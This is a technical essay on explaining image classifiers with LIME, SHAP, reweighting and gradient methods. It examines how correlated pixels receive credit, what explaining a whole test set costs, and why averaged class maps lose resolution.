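The maps show that ink in certain places goes with certain predictions, but not that the network relies on that ink. A network could ignore the bottom of every six and produce the same map, as long as it found the sixes some other way. The authors go further than their maps allow when they conclude that the network recognises sixes more by the bottom of the digit than by the top stroke, which it uses for fives. They also say that the most distinctive part of a nine is where the ring joins the stem.

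They also take the uncoloured edges of the maps as a sign that the edge pixels have no effect on the predictions, which does not follow either. If a pixel is blank in more than 95% of the test images, its 5% and 95% quantiles are both zero. The high and low targets are then the same, so the pixel's value in the map is zero however ink there would affect the prediction.

### Two pixels that tend to agree

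A pixel can score highly even if the model doesn't use it. In a small example, ten images each have two pixels, A and B. Each pixel is on in half of the images, and the two match in eight of the ten. The model predicts "positive" whenever A is on and never uses B.

To raise B's average from 0.5 to 0.9, the method gives each image with B on a weight of 1.8 and each image with B off a weight of 0.2. To lower it to 0.1, it swaps the weights.

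| A | B | Number of images | Weight when B averages 0.9 | Weight when B averages 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 4 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| On | Off | 1 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Off | On | 1 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Off | Off | 4 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

The model classifies the images in the top two rows as positive. When B's average is 0.9, these images carry (4 × 1.8 + 1 × 0.2)/10 = 0.74 of the total weight. When B's average is 0.1, they carry (4 × 0.2 + 1 × 1.8)/10 = 0.26. B's score is the difference, 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48. The same shift in A's average gives A a score of 0.80, so B scores 60% as high as A, even though A is the only pixel the model uses.

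SHAP with the marginal value function gives B exactly zero in every image, because the model uses only pixel A and revealing B does not affect how the method fills in A. LIME would also give B zero, apart from sampling noise, if the two pixels were in different superpixels.

The conditional value function gives a different result. Suppose both pixels are on. With nothing revealed, the expected output is 0.5. Revealing B raises it to 0.8, because A is probably on as well, and revealing A raises it to 1. Averaging each pixel's contribution over the two orders gives 0.35 for A and 0.15 for B. This version of SHAP, like entropic variable projection, credits B for carrying information about A. The disagreement therefore comes from how the methods treat correlated pixels, not from whether they are local or global.

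The zero can be used to judge whether erasing B would change a prediction, while the 0.74 and the 0.26 can be used to judge whether images with B on get more positive predictions. Reweighting could even give a high score to a variable that the model never received, as long as the test set records it.

### The case for keeping correlations

Bachoc and colleagues deliberately keep the correlations between variables. They argue that a model's outputs mean little far from the distribution of the data it learned from, and changing one variable at a time can produce inputs that never occur. Ethik AI gives the example of an 18-year-old with a PhD. SHAP creates a similar problem with handwriting when it fills in pixels from other images, because the network's reaction to these composite digits may reveal little about how it treats real ones. Reweighting avoids this by using only digits that people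 wrote.

Ethik AI's reweighting can also be very uneven. The average age in its census data is about 39, and moving it to 25 puts half of the total weight on 14% of the people. The default low target, an average age of 19, is even more extreme. Ethik AI acknowledges that the smallest possible divergence may still be large, and that certifying a model would require a limit on it.

At almost every pixel in MNIST, more than 5% of the images have no ink there, so the low target, the 5% quantile, is zero, the lowest possible value. Reaching an average of zero would mean giving no weight to any image with ink at that pixel. The theorem behind the method excludes this case because it requires a target strictly between the lowest and highest values, though an optimiser can get close. For a pixel that is often fully inked, the map in effect compares images with ink there to images without it.

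The revised paper also proves that the reweighted test set approaches the reweighted distribution of all possible data as the test set grows. The error bound shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/(p+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of test images and $p$ is the number of pixels. With 784 pixels, halving the bound would take $2^{786}$ times as many images, so it guarantees almost nothing for image data. A single value in the map should converge much faster than the full distribution, because it is a weighted average over images.

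### Separating correlation from use

The paper describes a way to tell whether a variable matters in itself or only through its correlation with another. The method adds constraints to the reweighting so that it shifts one variable's average while holding the other's fixed and bringing their covariance to zero.

They tested this on 2,000 synthetic observations with three variables. The output depended positively on variable 1, negatively on variable 3, and not at all on variable 2, which had a correlation of 0.5 with variable 1. Shifting variable 2 on its own changed the share of positive outputs. Once they added the constraints, this effect disappeared, while variable 1 kept its influence. They also computed Shapley values of about 0.45, 0.06 and 0.49 for the three variables. These values divide up the variance of the output, so they are not the SHAP values discussed so far. They do not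 show whether the 0.06 for variable 2 reflects use or correlation. The Shapley calculation took 110 seconds, and reweighting took 4 seconds.

In an earlier test with five independent variables and a million observations, plain reweighting recovered the signs and order of all the coefficients. That fits the two-pixel example, since reweighting assigns importance to an unused variable only when it is correlated with a used one.

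Applying the correction to MNIST would be much harder. In the two-pixel example, removing the covariance while raising B's average to 0.9 brings the positive rate back to 0.5, as it should, but only by giving a weight of 4.5 to the one image in which B is on and A is off. Neighbouring pixels in a handwritten digit have the same value far more often, so the result would depend on a handful of unusual images. Each pixel also has many correlated neighbours, and someone would have to choose which to constrain. Even then, some dependence could remain, because zero covariance only removes straight-line relationships. The correction was not tried on images.

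### Later uses and alternatives

Later papers have changed the constraint or the measure of closeness. The revised paper cites *Transport-based counterfactual models* (2021) as an adaptation of the original method to the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. That paper is by De Lara and colleagues, including Jean-Michel Loubes, who also worked on the original method. *Quantile-constrained Wasserstein projections for robust interpretability of numerical and machine learning models* (2022) combines the Wasserstein distance with constraints on quantiles instead of averages. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026), from JPMorgan's AI research group, is about estimating, explaining and improving a model's performance when the data change.

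*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) uses the same theorem to manipulate audits. Someone who controls the test set can reweight it so that a model appears to satisfy statistical parity, meaning it gives favourable decisions to different groups at equal rates. The altered data stay as close to the original as that goal allows. A small divergence from the original therefore does not guarantee that a reweighted test set represents the model's behaviour accurately.

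## What does it cost to explain a whole test set, and what makes it cheaper?

LIME and KernelSHAP spend most of their time running the classifier on altered copies of each image. For n images, the total time is roughly

$$T = n\,(m\,b\,t + c)$$

Here m is the number of feature subsets the method tries per image, and b is the number of background images it uses to fill in the features left out of each subset. Each image needs m × b runs of the model, or queries, and each query takes time t. The last term, c, is the fixed time per image for cutting it into superpixels and fitting the linear model. b is 1 for LIME, which has no background set, and for SHAP with a single baseline image.

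The background rows can easily account for most of KernelSHAP's running time. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) gives timings for LIME and KernelSHAP on tabular data, using an A100 graphics processor. LIME made 500 queries and took 14.6 seconds per prediction. KernelSHAP tried only 64 subsets but filled each one from 32 background rows, so it made 2,048 queries and took 53.7 seconds. Each query took about 29 milliseconds for LIME and 26 for KernelSHAP, so the number of queries explains nearly all of the difference in running time.

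The fixed overhead matters when there are few queries. *Shapley Explanation Networks* (2021) compares KernelSHAP with 40 subsets and with the default number, which is at least 2,048. The default used more than 50 times as many subsets but took only 6 to 12 times as long, depending on the network.

In the MNIST comparison, LIME took about 25 seconds per image and SHAP about 35, but their settings are unknown. If LIME made its default 1,000 model queries, each query took about 25 milliseconds. If SHAP used KernelSHAP's default of 3,616 subsets and one baseline image, each query took about 10 milliseconds. With 100 background images, SHAP would have made 100 times as many queries, each taking about 0.1 milliseconds.

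### Running times in other studies

Later studies timed the methods on several kinds of images. Balve and Hendrix (2024), in *Interpretable breast cancer classification using CNNs on mammographic images*, explained a small network that sorts mammograms into normal, benign and malignant. *FastSHAP* (2021), whose faster method is described below, reports timings for ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on a V100 graphics processor. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) covers satellite images, and *SSplain* (2025) covers MNIST and photographs of infants' retinas. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) and *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) use photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. The last column of the table scales each time up to 10,000 images.

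| Source | Images and model | Method | Seconds per image | Hours for 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FastSHAP* | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | KernelSHAP, 196 superpixels | 27.2 | 76 |
| Balve and Hendrix | Mammograms, small network | LIME | 50.5 | 140 |
| | | KernelSHAP, 100 superpixels | 4.48 | 12 |
| | | Grad-CAM | 0.29 | 0.8 |
| *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* | Satellite images | LIME | 28.6 | 80 |
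| *SSplain* | MNIST | KernelSHAP | 0.23 | 0.6 |
| | Retinas | KernelSHAP | 29.6 | 82 |
| *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | SHAP | 2.00 | 5.6 |
| | ImageNet, ResNet-101 | SHAP | 4.11 | 11 |
| Prabhakaran and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | KernelSHAP, 50 superpixels | 0.42 | 1.2 |
| | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | KernelSHAP, 50 superpixels | 1.35 | 3.8 |

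At the speed reported in *SSplain*, KernelSHAP would explain MNIST's 1,028 test images of sevens in about four minutes instead of ten hours. Larger images and models still take much longer.

Much of the progress has come from reducing the time per query. With default settings, KernelSHAP tries 2,440 subsets for 196 superpixels, so the 2021 timing on ResNet-50 works out at 11 milliseconds a query. Prabhakaran and colleagues ran 1,024 subsets through the same type of network in 0.42 seconds, or 0.4 milliseconds a query. Newer hardware could explain part of that gap. Batching could explain more, because a graphics processor is far more efficient when it processes many altered copies of an image at once.

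Neither LIME nor SHAP is always faster. LIME took 11 times as long as KernelSHAP on the mammograms, but it was faster on MNIST. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) found an even larger gap in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, a study of how business researchers use these methods. They produced about 1.2 million explanations of models trained on simulated tables with 10 to 30 features. Each explanation took about 0.1 seconds with LIME and 30 to 90 seconds with SHAP. On a server with 80 processor cores, running 30 jobs at a time, the total was about an hour for LIME and 27.6 days for SHAP. A likely reason for SHAP's slowness is the size of the background, which they usually set at 500 rows. They explained only 100 test rows per model because they considered running SHAP on entire test sets infeasible.

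Speed also doesn't indicate how stable a method's explanations are. Balve and Hendrix repeated LIME five times on one mammogram and got substantially different maps, while KernelSHAP's maps varied less. Grad-CAM gives the same map every time because it involves no random sampling. Balve and Hendrix preferred Grad-CAM because its maps matched the lesions best, but they judged the match by eye. A good match doesn't establish that the network relied on the lesion, and this network missed more than half of the malignant cases.

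Computing accurate SHAP values for single pixels takes far longer than a default run. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) computed reference values for 50 MNIST images with Shapley sampling, which reveals the pixels in many random orders and averages each pixel's contribution. Running it until the values settled took about 4 hours, or nearly five minutes per image. At that rate, all the test sevens would take about 82 hours. The reported 6 million evaluations are probably per image, since that gives a time per evaluation close to the one in their experiment on DNA sequences.

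### Fewer images, fewer features

The simplest way to reduce computing time is to explain a random sample of the class. If a pixel's attribution varies between images with a standard deviation of τ, the signed mean over n images has a typical error of about τ/√n. At the original speeds, explaining 100 of the 1,028 sevens would have taken 41 minutes with LIME and 58 with SHAP. If τ is 0.05, the map from those 100 images would typically be off by about 0.005 at each pixel, which is small compared with a strong attribution but could obscure a weak one.

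With KernelSHAP's default settings, going from 784 pixels to 50 superpixels only reduces the number of subsets from 3,616 to 2,148. Lowering the number of subsets below the default reduces computation more, and fewer features need fewer subsets for the same accuracy.

Prabhakaran and colleagues tested how few subsets KernelSHAP needs. Their method, MorphoSHAP, runs KernelSHAP on connected shapes in the image, such as a dark disc or a bright bar. They varied the number of subsets from 32 to 4,096 and measured how quickly the class score fell when they removed the most important shapes, and how quickly it rose when they put them back. They settled on 1,024 subsets, but above 256, neither measure changed to three decimal places. This may be because many images contained only a few shapes. Eight shapes have 256 possible subsets, so KernelSHAP could try them all and get exact values. Having few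 shapes would also explain why MorphoSHAP took only 0.09 to 0.16 seconds an image.

For a class map, it's better to divide every image into the same grid, as *FastSHAP* does with 14 by 14 squares, so that each feature covers the same position in every image.

### Gradients

Access to the network's internals removes the need for most of the queries. A single backward pass computes the gradient for all pixels at once, showing how fast the class score would change with each one. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient at points along a straight line from the baseline to the image, then multiplies it by each pixel's difference from its baseline value. DeepSHAP approximates Shapley values layer by layer and chains the results together. Grad-CAM weights each feature map in a late layer by its average gradient, adds the maps up and drops the negative values, so it doesn't estimate SHAP values.

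*FastSHAP* reports that on CIFAR-10, DeepSHAP was about 84 times faster than KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients 500 times faster and Grad-CAM 1,200 times faster. But those ratios depend on how slowly KernelSHAP runs. When Prabhakaran and colleagues ran KernelSHAP with 50 superpixels, it took 0.82 seconds an image, averaged over three networks, while Integrated Gradients took 1.64 seconds. Grad-CAM was still much faster than both, at 0.02 seconds.

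Ancona and colleagues prove that Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, the method behind DeepSHAP, give exact Shapley values for a linear model with a baseline of zero. For other models the values can differ from the exact ones, and unlike sampling noise, this error need not shrink as one averages over more images. DASP, the method Ancona and colleagues propose, also needs access to the network, but it comes closer to the true values. It computes the mean and variance of each layer's input over random subsets of a given size and passes those through the network, instead of sampling the subsets. On MNIST, sampling methods needed significantly more evaluations to match DASP's accuracy.

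### Better sampling

Another way to reduce computation is to choose the subsets more carefully. Paired sampling evaluates each random subset along with its complement, the features left out. Antithetic sampling applies the same idea to orders, revealing the features first in a random order and then in reverse. Suppose two pixels only matter together. Whichever is revealed second gets all the credit for their joint effect, so averaging over an order and its reverse gives each pixel half, as Shapley's formula does. If a model has no interactions among three or more features, one such pair of orders gives the exact SHAP values.

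Real models have more complicated interactions, but the gain is still useful. *FastSHAP* reports how many evaluations each sampler needed to reach a fixed accuracy on three tabular datasets with between 12 and 96 features:

| Sampler | Evaluations needed |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1,200 to 2,000 |
| KernelSHAP with paired sampling | 250 to 1,000 |
| Random orders | 300 to 1,000 |
| Random orders with antithetic sampling | 200 to 500 |

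Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) save queries in *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* by assuming that a pixel interacts mainly with its neighbours. C-Shapley evaluates only square patches of up to 4 by 4 pixels, which takes about four queries per pixel, or 3,136 for an MNIST image. On a network that tells threes from eights, masking the pixels that C-Shapley ranked highest reduced the network's confidence more than masking those that KernelSHAP ranked highest with the same number of queries. Chen and colleagues also prove that C-Shapley's error is small if distant pixels add almost no information about a pixel once its neighbours are known. If that condition fails, averaging over more images may not remove the error.

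### A smaller background

SHAP queries the model b times for each subset, so shrinking the background set reduces the number of queries in direct proportion. Wang and colleagues tried SHAP on simulated data with 500 and with 2,000 background rows. The larger set took four times as many queries but made no significant difference to how well SHAP recovered the true effects. Their data were tables with at most 30 features, and images may need more background rows.

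Replacing the whole background with its average image reduces b to 1, but it also changes what SHAP measures, because a network's score for a blurred average of all ten digits can be quite different from its average score on the digits themselves.

A class map can be computed with less computation by drawing only one random order of the pixels and one random background image for each explanation. Each explanation is then very noisy, but its expected value is exactly the SHAP value for the full background, because that value is itself an average over orders and background images. Averaging over the class removes much of the noise.

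### Networks that predict SHAP values

The largest savings come from training a second network, an explainer, that takes in an image and outputs all its attributions in one pass. Computing thousands of accurate SHAP values as training examples would defeat the purpose. FastSHAP avoids this by repeatedly drawing an image x, a class and a random subset S, and adjusting the explainer to reduce

$$\Big(v_x(S) - v_x(\varnothing) - \sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x)\Big)^2$$

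KernelSHAP minimises this error separately for each image. In FastSHAP, one network produces the attributions φ for every image, so what it learns from some images carries over to others. FastSHAP also uses a surrogate, a copy of the classifier trained to reproduce the original's predictions when parts of the image are masked. The surrogate approximates the conditional value function with only one query per subset.

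After training, FastSHAP explained 1,000 images in 0.04 minutes, while KernelSHAP took 454 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 1,090 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Training FastSHAP took 694 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 146 on Imagenette. Including training, FastSHAP is therefore faster after about 1,530 images on CIFAR-10 and 135 on Imagenette. At CIFAR-10's rates, it would be slower than KernelSHAP for a single class of about 1,000 images, but for 10,000 images it would take about 12 hours instead of 76. Where KernelSHAP needs only 0.42 seconds an image, the break-even point would be near 100,000 images, although faster hardware would shorten FastSHAP's training too.

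FastSHAP's attributions did fairly well in two tests on CIFAR-10. One test removes the most important regions first and measures the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better. FastSHAP scored 0.42 and KernelSHAP 0.64. The other test keeps only the most important regions, so higher is better, and both methods scored 0.78. KernelSHAP with the same surrogate as FastSHAP scored 0.54 and 0.86, which is worse than FastSHAP on the removal test and better on the other. These tests don't measure how close the values are to true SHAP values, which nobody can compute exactly for 196 superpixels.

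A trained explainer has two drawbacks for class maps. If it consistently gives too little importance to the crossbar of a seven, averaging over images won't remove the error. The image version of FastSHAP also doesn't force the attributions to sum to the change in the model's score, so the class map no longer has a known total. Spreading the shortfall evenly over the features restores the total, but takes two queries per image.

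Later work has extended the idea to other problems. *FW-Shapley* (2025) trains explainers for weighted Shapley values, which give subsets of different sizes different influence. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes a one-pass explainer for text that reached high accuracy with as few as 5,000 training examples. The sampling method it replaced took 3.47 seconds per text on an A100, more than 150 times as long as one run of the classifier. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) describes a one-pass explainer for networks that simulate physical systems. KernelSHAP matched its accuracy on two of the test problems, but took about 950 and 3,600 times as long.

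### How to spend a fixed budget

Anyone who can't train an explainer has to divide a limited number of queries between images. Suppose the budget is B queries in all, with m for each of n randomly chosen images, so that B = nm. Let τ be the standard deviation of a pixel's true attribution between images, as before, and let σ²/m be the variance of the sampling noise in one image's estimate. If the estimator is unbiased, the variance of the signed mean is

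$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\tau^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\right)=\frac{\tau^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2}{B}$$

The second term depends only on the total budget. The first shrinks as n grows, so it is best to use as many images as possible with few queries each.

The mean absolute value, by contrast, keeps the noise. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of s, a pixel that the model ignores gets an average score of

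$$s\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.80\,s$$

With s = 0.02, that is about 0.016 for any number of images. Halving it takes four times as many queries per image.

The two rules therefore conflict. The table shows three ways to divide a million queries, assuming τ is 0.05 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 at 1,000 queries per image.

| Images | Queries per image | Typical error of the signed mean | Mean absolute value of an ignored pixel |
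|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.0017 | 0.016 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.0008 | 0.050 |

The last row has the most accurate signed mean and by far the worst mean absolute value. In that row, the mean absolute value is 0.050 for a pixel the model ignores and only about 0.065 for a pixel with a true attribution of 0.05 in every image.

Noise raises the scores of weak pixels most. At s = 0.02, a pixel with a true attribution of 0.02 in every image scores 0.023, while one with 0.06 scores 0.060. As a result, parts of the map that should be dark look faintly lit.

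Noise on this scale is common in practice. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) compares a 500-sample KernelSHAP run with reference values for the same model. The two maps shared only three or four of their ten most important patches, an overlap of 0.211 (the number of shared patches divided by the number in either set).

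Replacing the mean absolute value with the root mean square is one way around the problem. For each image, one splits the queries into two independent halves, estimates the attributions from each half, and multiplies the two estimates for each pixel. Because their errors are independent, the product of two unbiased estimates is on average the square of the true attribution, which is zero for an ignored pixel. Averaging the products over the images and taking the square root gives an importance score whose noise shrinks as n grows, so using many images with few queries each works well again.

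### How few queries are too few?

KernelSHAP needs a minimum number of subsets in practice because it fits one coefficient per feature. In *OperatorSHAP*, 512 subsets for 256 features left the regression close to unsolvable, and accuracy fell sharply on three of the physics problems. Random orders don't have this limit, since a single order gives an unbiased, though noisy, estimate for all 784 pixels of an MNIST image. With one baseline, this takes 785 queries per image, or about 807,000 for 1,028 sevens, compared with 3.7 million for KernelSHAP's default.

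LIME becomes biased when it queries the model on only a few altered copies of an image. Its ridge regression shrinks coefficients towards zero, and Wang and colleagues point out that the penalty stays the same however many copies are used. With LIME's default weights, the shrinkage is around 1% for 1,000 copies and at least 14% for 50. Averaging over images does not remove this shrinkage.

The fixed cost per image also sets a limit. If each image costs c before the first query and each query costs t, the signed mean is most accurate for a given total time when

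$$m=\frac{\sigma}{\tau}\sqrt{\frac{c}{t}}$$

With the numbers in the table above, σ/τ is about 12.6. The best number of queries per image is then about 126 if the fixed overhead equals 100 queries, and about 400 if it equals 1,000.

Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, tested rougher local explanations using Anchor, a text method that looks for words that keep a prediction the same when the rest of the text changes at random. Running the published code on 10,000 documents took almost two days, and optimising the code cut this to a little over an hour. They then made each explanation less precise, skipped words that could no longer reach the top of the ranking, and stopped early. These steps made the aggregation up to 30 times faster, with very little loss of quality. One of the cuts, offering 50 replacements for each hidden word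 instead of 500, did not worsen the results and sometimes improved them.

They also found that common words can rank too high, in this case because Anchor's occasional false alarms add up. To correct for this, they assume that a fixed share of the words Anchor selects are mistakes, drawn from the same distribution as the words it doesn't select, and they subtract that share before ranking the rest.

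## Why do averaged maps lose resolution?

Averaging blurs a class map partly because LIME scores whole superpixels, whose borders fall in different places in different images. Objects and strokes also change position from image to image, so the average at a position depends partly on how often something important is there. Explaining more images, or making more queries for each, removes sampling noise but does not make the map sharper.

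### Superpixels smear the scores

A LIME score belongs to a whole patch, and Garreau and Mardaoui prove what it contains when the model is linear. Suppose the model multiplies the value $x_u$ of each pixel u by a coefficient $\lambda_u$ and adds up the results. With enough altered copies, the score of patch J is

$$\beta_J=\sum_{u\in J}\lambda_u\,(x_u-r_u)$$

where $r_u$ is the value that LIME paints over pixel u when it switches the patch off. If LIME paints hidden patches black, $r_u$ is zero, and the score is the sum of each pixel's coefficient times its ink. Garreau and Mardaoui tried this on an MNIST digit, with a model whose coefficients grow towards the lower right corner. One patch in that area scored zero despite the large coefficients, because it contained no ink.

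Adding up the contributions of the pixels in a patch hides the differences between them. If one pixel contributes 0.5, another −0.4 and the rest nothing, the patch scores 0.1. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) describes LIME's heatmaps as giving every pixel the score of its patch. Both pixels therefore get 0.1, even though one of them counted against the class.

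By default, LIME hides a patch by painting it in its own mean colour. The differences $x_u-r_u$ then sum to zero, so a patch whose pixels all have the same coefficient in a linear model scores zero, however much the model relies on it. Suppose half of a patch is ink and half is blank, and a linear model adds 0.01 to its score for every inked pixel. Painting the patch an even grey leaves the total ink unchanged, so the output stays the same and LIME assigns the patch zero importance. A convolutional network's output would probably change, because the edge between ink and background is lost.

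Garreau and Mardaoui also tested whether LIME's score for a patch resembles a sum over its pixels when the model is a neural network. They summed the Integrated Gradients values in each patch and compared the five highest-scoring patches with LIME's top five. The overlap (1 is a perfect match) was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. It fell to 0.71 for a 12-layer network and to 0.35 for Inception on larger photographs, compared with about 0.05 for a random list. The sum therefore describes LIME's scores very well for a very simple network but only roughly for a deep one.

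Suppose only one pixel in a row matters, and it contributes 0.6 in every image. LIME cuts the row into patches of five pixels, with the borders falling at random. The important pixel always gets 0.6. Its neighbour gets 0.6 when the two share a patch, which happens in four images out of five, and zero otherwise, so its average score is 0.48.

| Distance from the important pixel | Share of images in which both lie in the same patch | Average score |
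|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5/5 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 4/5 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 3/5 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 2/5 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 0.12 |
| 5 or more | 0 | 0 |

The average spreads one pixel's importance over nine pixels. In a two-dimensional image with patches of 5 by 5, the importance would spread over 81. Explaining more images brings the scores closer to those in the table but does not narrow the spread. Random borders still put the peak at the right pixel, whereas borders that were the same in every image would produce a sharp-edged block of five pixels, all at 0.6, with no sign of which one mattered.

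Patches in photographs are much larger than this. Garreau and Mardaoui observed about 60 patches per image. In a 299 by 299 pixel photograph, that is about 1,500 pixels per patch, the area of a square 39 pixels wide.

The patch borders also affect the size of the scores, because LIME scores each patch lower when a stroke is split between more patches. If hidden patches are painted black and the model responds only to a complete stroke, a single stroke pixel falling into the next patch lowers the first patch's score from 1 to about 0.5 and raises the neighbour's from 0 to about 0.5. Even if the neighbour's other 29 pixels are blank, all 30 get that score on the map.

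*LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that noise in an image changes the shapes and sizes of its superpixels, and with them the areas that LIME marks as relevant. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) compares several segmentation algorithms on biological images and finds that quickshift, LIME's default, picks out more irrelevant areas than the others. The best results on malaria images came from an algorithm that makes very small, evenly sized patches, though it might do worse where the important features are large and uneven. Smaller patches would narrow the smear in a class map, and scoring single pixels with SHAP or Integrated Gradients would remove it.

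### Importance gets mixed up with position

Averaging pixel scores blurs the map when important features appear in different places in different images, even if every score is accurate. Suppose a classifier recognises horses mainly by a photographer's watermark. The watermark adds 0.6 to the score for "horse" and sits in one of the four corners at random. The horse's mane adds 0.2 and always appears in the same place. Each corner contains the watermark in a quarter of the photographs, so each corner averages 0.6/4 = 0.15. The mane averages 0.2, which makes it the brightest spot on the map even though the watermark adds three times as much to the score.

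In general, the average at a position is p × a, where p is the share of images in which something important lies there and a is its average attribution in those images. A low value can mean that the thing matters little or that it rarely appears there, and the map alone does not show which.

Other aggregation rules give different results for the same photographs:

| Rule | Each corner | Mane |
|---|---|---|
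| Signed mean | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Mean absolute value | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Root mean square | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Average importance | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The root mean square ranks the corners above the mane, but it also fails if the watermark can appear in enough places. If the watermark is equally likely to appear in any of k places, its mean in each is 0.6/k and its root mean square is 0.6/√k. The mean falls below the mane's 0.2 when k is greater than 3, and the root mean square does when k is greater than 9. Average importance leaves out the images in which a position has no attribution, so the watermark keeps its 0.6 wherever it appears, but stray marks also keep their full value.

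The plain average preserves the total. The four corners still add up to 0.6, so anyone who suspected a watermark could find it by adding them. But people often draw these maps to find shortcuts they do not yet suspect.

In *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, Hinns and Martens (2024) use a classifier that separates horses from zebras to argue that averaging would obscure a watermark that could be anywhere in the image. They add that many shortcuts depend on what an object is rather than where it is, so they count objects by name instead of averaging pixels. They also cite earlier work in which classifiers relied on watermarks in ImageNet and Pascal VOC, two standard collections of photographs.

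Smaller movements smear a feature instead of splitting it. Suppose a stroke is two pixels wide, each pixel contributes 0.1, and the stroke is equally likely to start at any of five neighbouring positions. The averages over the six pixels it can reach are 0.02, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.02, so the stroke in the averaged map is three times as wide and less than half as bright.

The signed mean can lose even more. If one of the two pixels contributes 0.1 and the other −0.1, the averages are 0.02, 0, 0, 0, 0 and −0.02. The pattern is strong in every image, but it almost completely cancels in the average because the positive pixel in one image falls on the negative pixel in another. The mean absolute value would keep the blurred stroke but lose the signs.

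### How much do strokes move in MNIST?

Centring MNIST's digits removes much of the variation in their position but not the differences in slant and shape. Tilting a 20-pixel-tall seven by 15 degrees about its centre moves the foot of its stem by about 2.6 pixels, roughly the width of a stroke.

In *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, Lin and Fukuyama (2026) use this kind of movement to explain a puzzling result. They trained three models on 20,000 MNIST images and tested them on another 5,000. Accuracy was 0.80 for a decision tree, 0.96 for XGBoost, which combines many trees, and 0.98 for a convolutional network. They then computed a SHAP value for every pixel and each of the ten digits, which gives 7,840 values per image.

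The pixels with the highest mean absolute values differed among the three models. For XGBoost and the network, the importance was spread almost evenly over the pixels. Lin and Fukuyama's explanation is that single pixels are not enough to tell digits apart. Another likely reason is that neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so two equally good models can rely on different ones.

Lin and Fukuyama plotted each image's SHAP values as a point using UMAP, which compresses long lists of numbers into two dimensions while trying to keep similar lists close together. The points clustered by digit for XGBoost, but for the network only 5, 7, 8 and 9 formed clusters and the other six digits merged into one group, even though the network was the most accurate of the three models.

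One proposed explanation for the lost resolution is that a convolutional network detects curves and edges wherever they occur. The same stroke covers different pixels in different images of a digit, so the SHAP values do not line up from one image to the next. A second is that SHAP's additive form assigns one number to each pixel, although the network responds to groups of pixels.

Movement of the strokes between images is a plausible cause of the missing clusters, but the experiment does not test it. Such a test would repeat the analysis with the digits shifted or straightened so that the strokes line up, which should bring the clusters back if the explanation is right. Movement cannot be the whole cause, because XGBoost learned from the same moving strokes and its SHAP values clustered well. To explain the difference, movement would have to matter more for a model that recognises a stroke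 in any position than it does for XGBoost.

Sampling noise is another possible cause. Tree models have their own efficient algorithm for SHAP values, but Lin and Fukuyama say that networks need a sampling method, usually KernelSHAP. Errors from that sampling could also scatter the points. Lin and Fukuyama acknowledge that UMAP can produce false clusters. Seven, the digit that Bachoc and colleagues averaged, was one of the four digits that did form a cluster with the network.

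The comparison on the sevens is another reason to think that movement does limited damage on MNIST. The map from entropic variable projection is roughly the average seven minus the average digit, so strokes that shift between images blur it too. Bachoc and colleagues still judged its resolution to be higher than that of the averaged LIME map. LIME's patches explain this difference more readily than movement, which affects both maps.

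### Averaging images that line up

Averages are more informative when each position means the same thing in every image. Brain researchers ensure this by registration, fitting every scan to a common template. In *Metabolic inflammation, brain age and cognitive functioning*, Maurer, Kozarzewski and colleagues (2025) registered 137 brain scans from one weight-loss trial and 100 from another for a convolutional network that estimates people's ages from them.

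Maurer and colleagues first fitted each scan to the template with a linear transformation, which adjusts the brain as a whole, and used the SHAP package to score every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel). Because brains also differ in the shapes of their parts, they then warped the SHAP maps with a more flexible transformation that makes the same structures overlap better. They tested whether the average SHAP value at each voxel differed from zero, corrected strictly for the number of tests, and reported only groups of at least 25 adjoining voxels.

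These groups lay in much of the white matter and in several parts of the grey matter. In both trials they included the caudate nucleus and the putamen, which are deep in the brain. Others were on the borders of the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled cavities, which Maurer and colleagues take as a sign that the network responds to thinning tissue. An average that can single out the caudate nucleus is far more specific than an average of unaligned photographs could be. But this test would miss a voxel that makes some brains look older and others younger if those effects average to zero.

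Warping the maps instead of the scans lets the model run on the kind of images it was built for. The same could be done with handwriting, by computing SHAP maps for the original sevens and then straightening the maps.

*Bias and generalizability of brain age prediction models* reports a similar result with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes a network's output back through its layers to divide it among the inputs. The lateral ventricles consistently rank highest in the averages, which cover healthy people from several datasets and two networks.

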